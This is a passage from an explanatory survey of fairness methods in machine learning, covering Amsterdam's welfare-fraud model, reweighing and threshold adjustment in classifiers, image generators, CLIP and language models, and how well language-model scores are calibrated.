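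The city went ahead with a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. The model also led to more investigations than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one.

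In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city could not compare the model with the caseworkers, and nobody knows whether women would have fared better without it.

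### Why the bias reversed

One explanation is that the training data did not resemble the applicants. More than half of the past investigations in the data had found that the case deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such records overestimates the risk of ordinary applicants. This explains why the model flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed that problem. It does not so easily explain why the bias changed direction, because the city's earlier test also used real applications, so the same mismatch existed when reweighing appeared to work.

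The weights may instead have overcorrected. The city calculated them from people caseworkers had chosen to investigate, who may have differed from applicants in general. If caseworkers investigated Dutch people on weaker grounds, as the caseworkers' bias suggests, more of the Dutch cases would have turned out to be harmless. Non-Dutch people would then have looked riskier in the records than they were among applicants, and the weights would have reflected that exaggerated difference.

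Over-correction could explain the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but it is a weaker explanation for the reversal between women and men. The city did not use sex in its weights, and men were still at a disadvantage in the test after reweighing, so something else probably changed between the test and the pilot. The applicants may have been different, or staff may have judged the flagged cases differently. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, and every count of wrongly flagged people depends on that label.

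The difference could also be due to chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, it would wrongly flag one sex at least 22% more often than the other by chance in nearly one pilot in five. If it wrongly flagged 20%, this would happen in about one pilot in twenty.

The available data are not enough to answer the question. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests and received only totals from the city. These totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they don't show whether the new bias fell mainly on Dutch women or on women and Dutch people separately. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its figures for the reweighed model differ from those in its own bias report. To distinguish between the explanations, the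 city would need to score the same pilot applications with both versions of the model and have staff judge the cases without knowing the scores.

### Adjusting a vendor's predictions

Amsterdam could retrain its model because it had built it. Many colleges buy early warning systems, which predict which students will fail to finish their programme, and their contracts prevent them from seeing or changing the model. McConvey and colleagues studied what such a college can achieve by adjusting the predictions. They could not use the vendor's model, so they trained their own on the college's records and treated it as if they could not see or change it. They applied six methods to its predictions and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

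Here, a positive decision is a prediction that a student will succeed, so no adviser contacts them. A false positive is a struggling student who gets no help, and a false negative is a successful student who takes an appointment that someone else needed. Before adjustment, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students.

| Method | Group compared | Effect |
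|---|---|---|
| Reject option | residency | gap in predicted success widened from 16 to 21 points |
| Adapted version of Lohia and colleagues' method | residency | share of struggling international students predicted to succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3% |
| Reversing predictions with high "bias scores" | gender | true positive rates almost equal, but share of struggling women predicted to succeed rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and of struggling men from 40.6% to 73.4% |
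| Equal rates of predicted success, with a target of 50% | all | about half of all students flagged |

The other two methods changed few predictions. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. In their clearest example, shown in the third row, the gap in true positive rates between women and men nearly disappeared because the method predicted success for almost everyone, including most of the students who needed help.

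The first two failures come from the two implementations that used group size to determine which group was disadvantaged. When the researchers instead designated the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged, the reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but it also left advisers unaware of more struggling domestic students. The adapted version of Lohia and colleagues' method changed nothing. It is unclear which group a college should favour, because the prediction counted as favourable also denies a student help.

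The failure in the fourth result comes from the 50% target the researchers chose, rather than from parity itself. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, that target would give each adviser 100 flagged students. An 80% target would also produce parity but would flag only 20% of each group, or 40 students per adviser. That rate is within the 8% to 25% range the researchers consider realistic.

McConvey and colleagues expect the general patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact figures. The data come from one college, and nobody has checked whether the replica's predictions match those of the vendor's model. The outcome "unsuccessful" includes students who transferred or ran out of money as well as those who failed. The test data included only 42 students whose gender was unknown or recorded as neither female nor male, too few to produce reliable results for that group.

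### One threshold tool in eight evaluations

Narla tested one post-processing tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, on records from courts, lenders, law schools, health surveys and schools. It worked best on the law school data, where the model predicts who will pass the bar exam. Applied to a gradient boosting model, it cut the gap in predicted pass rates between minority and other students from 35 percentage points to 3.

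The same tool was also tested on lending data. The original Lending Club model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest-income quarter, although the lowest-income quarter defaulted only 1.4 times as often. Adjusting the thresholds brought the ratio of predicted defaults close to one, but it raised predicted defaults in every income group. A lender that refused loans based on these predictions would turn away far more poor borrowers than before. On farm loans, the adjustment widened the gap between types of business from under one percentage point to about three, and it raised predicted defaults from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, when only 5% of the loans had defaulted.

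Narla could not determine how much of this damage the parity constraint caused, because the tool's goal of balanced accuracy would by itself raise predicted defaults, and the study did not test that goal without the constraint. The 14 cases with a large initial gap, nine of which improved, are also not fully independent, because five use the same law school records. Keeping only one of the two analyses of those records leaves six improvements in 11 cases or seven in 12, depending on which is kept.

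A test before launch also cannot guarantee that a gap will stay closed, as Amsterdam found. Narla proposes a monitor that regularly checks the gap in selection rates, adds up any excess over a limit of about ten percentage points, and raises an alarm once the total is large enough. This catches a slow drift that no single check would reveal. Of 21 combinations of model and dataset, nine exceeded the limit from the start and triggered the alarm within two checks. Five more triggered it after Narla simulated the original gap gradually returning, and seven never did. Narla set the size of the simulated drift in advance, so the test cannot show how often gaps return in real use. The monitor is also quick partly because selection rates are known immediately. To track the measure that Amsterdam chose, a city would have to wait for investigators to decide which flags were wrong.

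## Reweighing in neural networks and generative models, 2019 to 2026

Weights change a classifier's decisions only where it cannot fit every training case. When people with the same features have different outcomes, the classifier must get some of them wrong, and the weights determine which errors count more in training. A large neural network may have enough adjustable numbers, called parameters, to fit every training case. Since 2019, researchers have found that such a network, if trained for long enough, tends to make much the same decisions whatever the weights. Weights affect generative models, which produce text or images, more reliably because these models have to divide a fixed amount of probability among many possible outputs.

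### When a model can fit every case

Logistic regression shows why the effect fades. Suppose a lender uses a single feature, x. Every past borrower with an x of 1 or more repaid, and everyone with an x of 0 or less defaulted. Such data are separable, meaning that some boundary puts all the positive cases on one side and all the negative cases on the other. The model's score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)),

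where a controls how steeply the score rises with x. The boundary is the point where the score is 0.5, and any boundary between 0 and 1 classifies everyone correctly. A steeper curve then always lowers the loss, because it moves every score closer to 0 or 1. Training therefore keeps raising a and never reaches a best value.

Now give positive cases a weight of w₁ and negative cases a weight of w₀. If one borrower is at 1, another is at 0 and the rest are much farther away, the loss for a given steepness is lowest when the boundary is at about

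1/2 − ln(w₁/w₀) / (2a).

With weights of 256 to 1, the boundary is at 0.22 when a is 10 and at 0.47 when a is 100. As a grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint between the two nearest cases, whatever the weights. In 2017, Soudry and colleagues proved a general version of this for unweighted training, in which the boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest margin on both sides. That boundary depends only on where the cases lie, so counting some of them more heavily does not move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally analyzed how weights affect the training of deep networks.

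### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether practical networks behave the same way. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They weighted the two outcomes rather than groups of people, but reweighing also multiplies losses by weights.

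Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, most weight settings gave about the same share of dog labels as training without weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label. Among networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points, 78% agreed. The comparison is not exact, because the first figure uses majority votes of nine networks per setting, which removes some random variation. Still, it gives no sign that a large change in the weights affected the labels more than random variation did.

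Weights again made little difference when Byrd and Lipton reversed 5% of the training labels to test whether label errors would preserve the weights' effect. The network memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones. Recorded outcomes in lending and hiring are also noisy, since they contain errors and depend partly on luck.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, by training it further on a smaller dataset to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With extreme weights, its decisions took more than 100 epochs to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Weights can therefore still matter in ordinary fine-tuning.

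*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the photograph experiment with the same result. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined what weights do before their effect disappears. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two kinds and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 of training, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same solution, so the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

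### Keeping the effect of the weights

In the boundary formula, the weights matter as long as a stays small, which suggests either stopping training early or penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization). Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but does not limit the size of the parameters, did not restore it.

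Byrd and Lipton objected that the same weights can have a strong effect on a large network or none, depending on two unrelated settings, the regularization penalty and when training stops. For an ideal learner, by contrast, reweighing has the same effect as changing the threshold by an amount the designer can calculate from the weights.

Making a network larger can also raise its error rate on the groups that reweighing is meant to help. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. They weighted the four combinations of hair colour and sex equally. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst combination. As they widened the network, its overall accuracy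 improved, but its error rate on the worst combination rose above 60%, even though it classified every training image correctly.

The proposed explanation is that a large network can use sex as a shortcut for hair colour and memorise the few blond men who don't fit. A small network cannot memorise them, so weighting them heavily forces it to use the hair itself. A stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the worst error rate in large networks but lowered average accuracy.

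Subsampling, which removes examples of the common combinations until all are equally frequent, worked much better. It leaves as many exceptions to the shortcut as examples that fit it, so memorising the exceptions is no longer the easy solution. But it can discard most of the data. CelebA has only 1,387 images of blond men among its 162,770 training images, so cutting all four combinations of hair colour and gender to that size leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4%.

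Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the options on four image and text datasets. Their version of weighting drew rare combinations more often during training. They also tested group distributionally robust optimization, which keeps raising the weight of whichever combination has the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served combination. For the last column, they chose the settings and stopping time by overall accuracy, without group labels.

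| Training method | CelebA | Average of four datasets | Average if chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Weighting | 84.3% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Robust optimization | 86.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

When Idrissi and colleagues chose the stopping time carefully, weighting did almost as well as subsampling, which explains why weighting looks better in their results than in those of Sagawa and colleagues. The last column shows how much this choice matters, since an ordinary network chosen with group labels did better than a weighted network chosen without them. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is faster and remains stable during long training.

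Another option is to train the network as usual and then retrain only its last layer, which turns the learned features into a decision. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained the last layer on balanced data. This layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often cannot fit every training case, and reweighing has an effect again.

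They may need to be larger than usual, however. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that equalizes the error rates of a common and a rare class. If the rare class makes up a share r of the data, and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training examples, the rare class needs a weight of

(1 − r)/r + ((1 − r)/r − 1) × δ / (2r − δ).

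The first term is the standard weight, which makes both classes count equally. Suppose the rare class is 20% of the data and the layer has 500 inputs. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives 4.1, close to the standard weight of 4. With 2,500 examples it gives 7, and with 1,250 or fewer no weight can equalize the error rates. The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a squared-error loss, but tests on photographs also showed that larger weights were needed when examples were scarce.

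### Why generative models respond to weights

Reweighing still affects generative models because they must compromise between training examples. Many different outputs can follow the same prompt, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of others. A classifier that fits separable data does not face this compromise, because it can get every case right at once.

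Take all the training pictures with a given caption. Let p(x) be the share of pictures of kind x, w(x) their weight, and q(x) the probability that the model gives to that kind. Training with a weighted log-loss minimises

− Σ w(x) p(x) log q(x).

Because the values of q(x) must add up to 1, the minimum is at

q(x) = w(x) p(x) / Σ w(x) p(x).

A generative model trained on weighted examples learns to produce each kind of example in proportion to its frequency in the data times its weight. If 80 of 100 pictures captioned "doctor" show men and 20 show women, weights of 0.625 for the men and 2.5 for the women give each sex a total weight of 50. A model that fits the weighted data will then produce men and women equally often for that caption.

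Balanced data did not guarantee parity in classifiers, which apply a threshold to their scores. A generative model that samples outputs according to their probabilities avoids this problem. But developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes a language model favour its likelier answers. If reweighing leaves the model with a 60% chance of writing "he" and a 40% chance of writing "she", a temperature of 0.6 raises the share of "he" to 66%.

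Memorisation can also cancel the effect of the weights in a generative model. If every caption in the data is unique and the model memorises the picture that goes with each one, there is no trade-off between examples for the weights to change. This is less likely with very large datasets, because developers usually train on them for only a few passes.

### Weighted training of image generators

The doctor example assumes that each picture is labeled with who appears in it. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) calculated weights without such labels, using a small reference set with the desired mix of people. They trained a classifier to tell the reference pictures from those in the large, skewed set. If the classifier gives a picture a probability c of coming from the reference set, the picture's weight is proportional to c / (1 − c). Pictures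 of under-represented people look more like the reference set, so they receive larger weights.

Choi and colleagues tested this weighting with BigGAN, an image generator, on a version of CelebA in which 90% of the faces were female. The reference set was evenly split and ranged from a tenth of the skewed set's size to its full size. Compared with giving every picture equal weight, weighting reduced the generator's deviation from an even split by 49.3% on average. With 80% female faces, the reduction was 23.9%. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces.

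Image quality fell slightly, and Choi and colleagues warn that the under-represented faces may be less varied because the generator learns them from fewer examples. If only one of the 100 doctors in the earlier example were a woman, her picture would need a weight of 50, and everything the model learned about female doctors would come from that picture. Choi and colleagues also measured the split with another classifier, which was 98% accurate on real photographs but may consistently misclassify some generated ones.

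OpenAI adapted the method in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that removing violent and sexual images from the training data had made the data less balanced. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, and one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

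To correct the imbalance introduced by filtering, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the image's weight. If filters removed 75% of dog photographs and 50% of cat photographs from an evenly split dataset, each remaining dog photograph would count twice as much as each remaining cat photograph. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories rather than the filter's exact rule. After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from those in the unfiltered data by about 1%.

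That figure describes the weighted captions, not the pictures DALL·E 2 produced. For the pictures, OpenAI reported only that a model fine-tuned with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered model on known examples of bias. The weights were also meant only to reproduce the original data's distribution, including its surplus of male executives. OpenAI addressed the diversity of the people shown with a separate technique, applied when a user submits a prompt. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company later reduced the bias against generating women by loosening the filters that caused it.

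### Balancing the data for CLIP

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. Developers build it into many systems that search, label or create images, though it does not generate anything itself. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs, to test the effects of balancing the training data.

They calculated a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair, so that women and men would appear equally often and sex would be uncorrelated with occupation. They then kept each pair with a probability equal to its weight, which removed about 10% of the data. They chose this over weighting the loss because earlier studies had found that subsampling tends to work better.

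Balancing the data reduced two kinds of bias, but its timing affected them differently. Representation bias is a tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for images that give no evidence of either. It depended mainly on the data used last, even if that was only the final tenth of training. Association bias is a link between sex and occupation, measured much like a gap in selection rates. It changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short period of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct a general preference for "man", but it does less to reduce the association between men and occupations such as pilot.

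Even with balanced data, a model might associate pilots with men through a proxy, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried removing the correlation between sex and a list of such proxies, including computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but worsened association bias, probably because the data could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

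Balancing improved image classification on average but worsened searches that match images with captions, partly because it removed many pictures of people. This decline disappeared when the researchers filtered out poorly matched image-caption pairs and used SigLIP, a newer variant of CLIP. They asked this model which of two people, a man and a woman, had a given occupation. On one set of face photographs, balancing reduced the largest gap between the sexes for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points. Most of the gap remained, and the researchers concluded that balancing needs to be combined with other methods.

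Google DeepMind has since used the technique in a released model. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that one version of the original SigLIP associated random images with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time. The comparable SigLIP 2 model did so about 57% of the time. Balancing may not account for the whole drop, because SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and more multilingual data. Differences in accuracy between regions and income levels barely changed.

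### Language models

For language models, *weighting* covers several practices. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats data selection as the extreme case of weighting, in which some examples get a weight of zero, and recommends larger weights for under-represented groups to correct an imbalance directly. Developers also weight whole categories of text during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They often find the best mixture of categories on small models and apply it to large ones.

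Kamiran and Calders's method appears mostly where a language model is used as a classifier. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) cites it as the basis for the weights used to fine-tune models to recognise text that targets people by any of nine characteristics. Those weights compensate for rare kinds of example but do not make group and outcome independent. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that altering tabular training data before fine-tuning improved results further, but it tested three pre-processing methods other than reweighing.

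To change what a model writes, researchers more often add examples than reweigh them. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes continuing a model's pretraining on pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "the guy programmed at his computer" and the same sentence about a woman. Every occupation then appears equally often with each sex. Adding these pairs has the same effect on frequencies as weighting, but it also works when the original data contain no female programmers, which weighting cannot correct.

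*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) uses a weighted loss that pulls the model's probabilities towards a chosen distribution. This reduced bias but raised the model's loss at predicting hidden words by 12% to 56%. Adding ordinary language training reversed part of that increase. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapted robust optimization to fine-tune BERT models across several demographic characteristics, and reported much less bias with little drop in performance. These experiments mostly used models far smaller than today's chatbots, so they are weak evidence about what weighting would do in a current system.

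### Missing labels, many groups and later training

Kamiran and Calders could count the people in each group because the census recorded their sex. Text and images from the web rarely come with such records, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had to infer sex from the images and captions. Any errors in those guesses carry over into the weights. Choi and colleagues avoided individual labels, but their method still required assembling a reference set with the desired mix of people.

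The number of combinations also grows quickly as characteristics are added. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and five age bands make 70 groups, and with 100 occupations there are 7,000 combinations to balance. Some will have no examples, and others will have so few that their weights become very large. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method treats each characteristic separately, so it would require only about 1,400 conditions here, but it can leave combined groups, such as Black women, unbalanced.

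Even well-balanced pretraining data may not determine how a finished model behaves, because developers train language models in several stages. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Olmo-3-7B, after each of four stages, using 4,442 questions with many acceptable answers, such as naming a random butterfly. One answer made up more than 65% of the model's replies on 17.8% of the questions after pretraining, 35.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The questions were not about demographic groups, but the same narrowing could turn a slight tendency to portray doctors as men into a strong one.

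Most of the increase came from answers that changed when the researchers put the question in a different setting. Preferences that stayed the same across settings were mostly present after pretraining, and further fine-tuning removed fewer of them. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) likewise found that social biases become entrenched in pretraining and persist through fine-tuning. Corrections seem to be less durable. *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) reports that debiased models become biased again when fine-tuned on biased data. This may be because the original bias comes from a long period of training and the correction from a short one, as with association bias in CLIP.

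Preference training adds another source of imbalance. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, then scores the language model's output. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* that demographic skews in those choices pass through the reward model into the language model. They build demographic parity or equalized odds into the reward model's training and prove that the resulting fairness carries over to the language model.

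## Thresholds on language models used as classifiers, 2022 to 2026

Sakata and Fukuchi point out that retraining a large language model to meet a stricter parity requirement is rarely affordable. Many customers of commercial models cannot retrain them at all. They can still adjust a model's decisions without retraining if it answers a yes-or-no question about a person or a text, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a comment is abusive. Adjusting a threshold requires a score, so if the model returns only "yes" or "no", the user first has to recover one.

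### Three ways to get a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that after the question, "Yes" has a probability of 0.54, "No" has 0.36 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The score is the share of "Yes" among the two valid answers:

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, did this with multiple-choice answers labelled A and B. They presented the answers in both orders and averaged the results, since language models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

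Without token probabilities, a user can ask the same question many times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers vary, and use the share of "Yes" answers as the score. This costs more and adds noise. With 20 repetitions, a person whose long-run share is 0.6 will score below a threshold of 0.5 about one time in eight.

A user can also ask the model to state the probability as a number between 0 and 1, which takes only one answer. But if the model tends to give round numbers, many people will share a score, and exact parity may require choosing at random among them.

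### How well the scores are calibrated

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on US census records from 2018. Each model had to predict from ten features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, without any training on the task. The test covered 160,000 people, and the researchers trained two ordinary classifiers on 1.5 million others for comparison. To measure calibration error, they sorted the scores into ten bins and compared each bin's average score with its share of positive cases:

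calibration error = Σ (people in bin / all people) × |share positive − average score|.

In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a random high earner scores above a random low earner, and accuracy is measured at a threshold of 0.5. "Tuned" models have had instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests instead of just continuing a text.

| Model | Token probabilities: calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy | Stated number: calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy |
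|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.82 | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 69% | 0.25 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 68% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.85 | 74% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 78% |

The ordinary classifiers had calibration errors of 0.03 (logistic regression) and 0.00 (gradient boosting). Llama 3 70B ranked people better than logistic regression (0.86 against 0.79), but its scores were poorly calibrated, so it was less accurate at a threshold of 0.5 (69% or 70% against 74%).

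Instruction tuning turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Base models gave nearly everyone a token-probability score close to 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was 7 percentage points less confident than its accuracy justified, and the tuned version was 22 points too confident. Asking tuned models to state a probability as a number improved calibration for most of them, but they ranked people slightly less well. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the five census tasks that Cruz and colleagues tried, but not always the same one, so a user needs some labelled data to choose a model.

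*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) confirms the pattern on a wider set of tasks. The models often ranked people well but frequently scored everyone too high or everyone too low. Newer models vary widely in calibration. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models explain likelihoods in words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration, two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the others did worse. Explaining a likelihood is easier than estimating one from a person's record, so GPT-5.4's high score does not show that it would make a good credit model.

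A designer who fits thresholds to past cases does not need calibrated scores. If a model turns every score of 0.6 into 0.95 and every 0.4 into 0.1, a threshold between them still separates the same people. Calibration matters when the designer calculates the threshold from how much harm each type of error does, or has to combine the score with an estimate of the person's group.

The error can also differ between groups. The tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A single threshold on these scores would therefore require Black people to have a higher true chance. Separate thresholds for each group could have the same effect as a single threshold on the true probabilities, as they did for the mislabelled repayments in the example population. The other models showed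 smaller differences, and some base models erred in the opposite direction, so no single correction would work for all of them.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the token probabilities of the answer a poor score. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is Yes", the final answer only repeats that conclusion, so its probability will be close to 1 even in a borderline case. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem when comparing token probabilities with the models' stated confidence.

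Repeated sampling is less affected, because each run produces new reasoning that may reach a different conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and found that reasoning improved the calibration of repeated sampling in all 16 comparisons and usually worsened that of token probabilities. Token probabilities were the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, and repeated sampling was the best in 13 of 16 with it. However, those questions had correct answers that a better model could find, whereas nobody can know for certain whether an applicant will repay. More reasoning may not help a model express that kind of uncertainty. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident, and that deeper reasoning made them more so, especially where it did not improve their accuracy.

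Users may have no choice of method, because some commercial models do not provide token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, so *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) is too sweeping when it states that deployed models do not directly expose them, but commercial access has become patchy. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced access to token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud service in July 2025. A developer later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working for two preview models from one day to the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another forum user, J_Kvt, reported getting token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

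OpenAI's restrictions on token probabilities depend on the settings. According to an error message quoted in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support token probabilities. A developer who wanted them as a confidence signal for classification reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models supplied them with reasoning switched off, but not when the developer also required a fixed output format. These are users' reports, not official documentation, and access may differ for other versions.

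### Thresholds for toxic-comment detectors

Content moderation was an early test of post-processing outside tabular data. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained 14 small language models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, to detect toxic comments in two English datasets. They compared comments that mention religion, race or gender with comments that do not. A false positive is a harmless comment that the detector flags, so if the false positive rate is higher for comments that mention religion, for example, people who discuss religion are more likely to have harmless comments removed. The data do not record who wrote each comment, so the groups are defined by topic rather than by author.

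Baldini and colleagues tried three adjustments: Hardt, Price and Srebro's method, a single new threshold for all comments, and the Fair Score Transformer, which alters the scores to narrow the gap before applying a threshold. With the language model BERT, the Fair Score Transformer reduced the larger of the two error-rate gaps between comments that do and don't mention religion from 18 to 8 percentage points. For comments that mention Muslims, the gap fell from 20 to 11 points. Adjusting by gender left the gap for comments about LGBT people at 15 points.

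The standard exact form of Hardt, Price and Srebro's method also narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy somewhat. Moving the common threshold sometimes helped on one dataset but did little on the other. Calibrating the scores before using the Fair Score Transformer did not improve the results significantly. All the adjustments ran in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop.

The gap also depended on the random seed used in training. Baldini and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large, one of the larger models, several times on the same data with different seeds. Its balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%, but the error-rate gap for religion ranged from 11 to 30 points. A threshold fitted to one of these models could therefore be wrong for another with similar accuracy.

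### Asking for equal treatment

Users can also ask a language model to treat groups equally. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024), Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets, with sex as the protected characteristic. They first told the models, for example, to ignore sex completely or to give women and men positive predictions at the same rate. Some instructions helped some models, but none worked reliably across all the models.

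They then tried several ways to improve on handwritten instructions. In one, a language model wrote a new instruction, received the selection rates it produced, and tried again, for 100 rounds. In another, the prompt included solved examples of similar people of the same sex, with a larger share of positive examples for women than for men. The third approach, used for larger models, had the model classify 40 people at once and then reverse some borderline decisions if the selection rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The table shows results on the Adult data. A selection-rate ratio of 1 means parity.

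| Model | Change to the prompt | Accuracy | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 83% | 0.36 |
| | optimised instruction | 81% | 0.55 |
| | chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | none | 79% | 0.51 |
| | optimised instruction | 78% | 0.95 |
| | chosen examples | 76% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 78% | 0.53 |
| | revising its decisions | 71% | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet | none | 79% | 0.50 |
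| | revising its decisions | 73% | 0.98 |

The optimised instructions and chosen examples look better here than they would in use, because Cherepanova and colleagues picked them partly by the selection rates they produced on the test data. The results for revised decisions are weak because both models ended up less accurate than a program that predicts a low income for everyone, which is right about 76% of the time. Chance would also trigger many of the revisions, since a batch of 20 women and 20 men with the same true selection rate of 25% will show a gap of more than 15 points about one time in five.

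Chosen examples work much like group-specific thresholds, since they make a positive decision easier to get for one sex than the other. They also require knowing each person's sex at decision time, so an employer who used them would probably face the same legal objections. A better ratio of selection rates does not guarantee more equal errors. On a second income dataset, chosen examples raised Mistral 7B's selection-rate ratio from 0.86 to 0.99, but its equalized-odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

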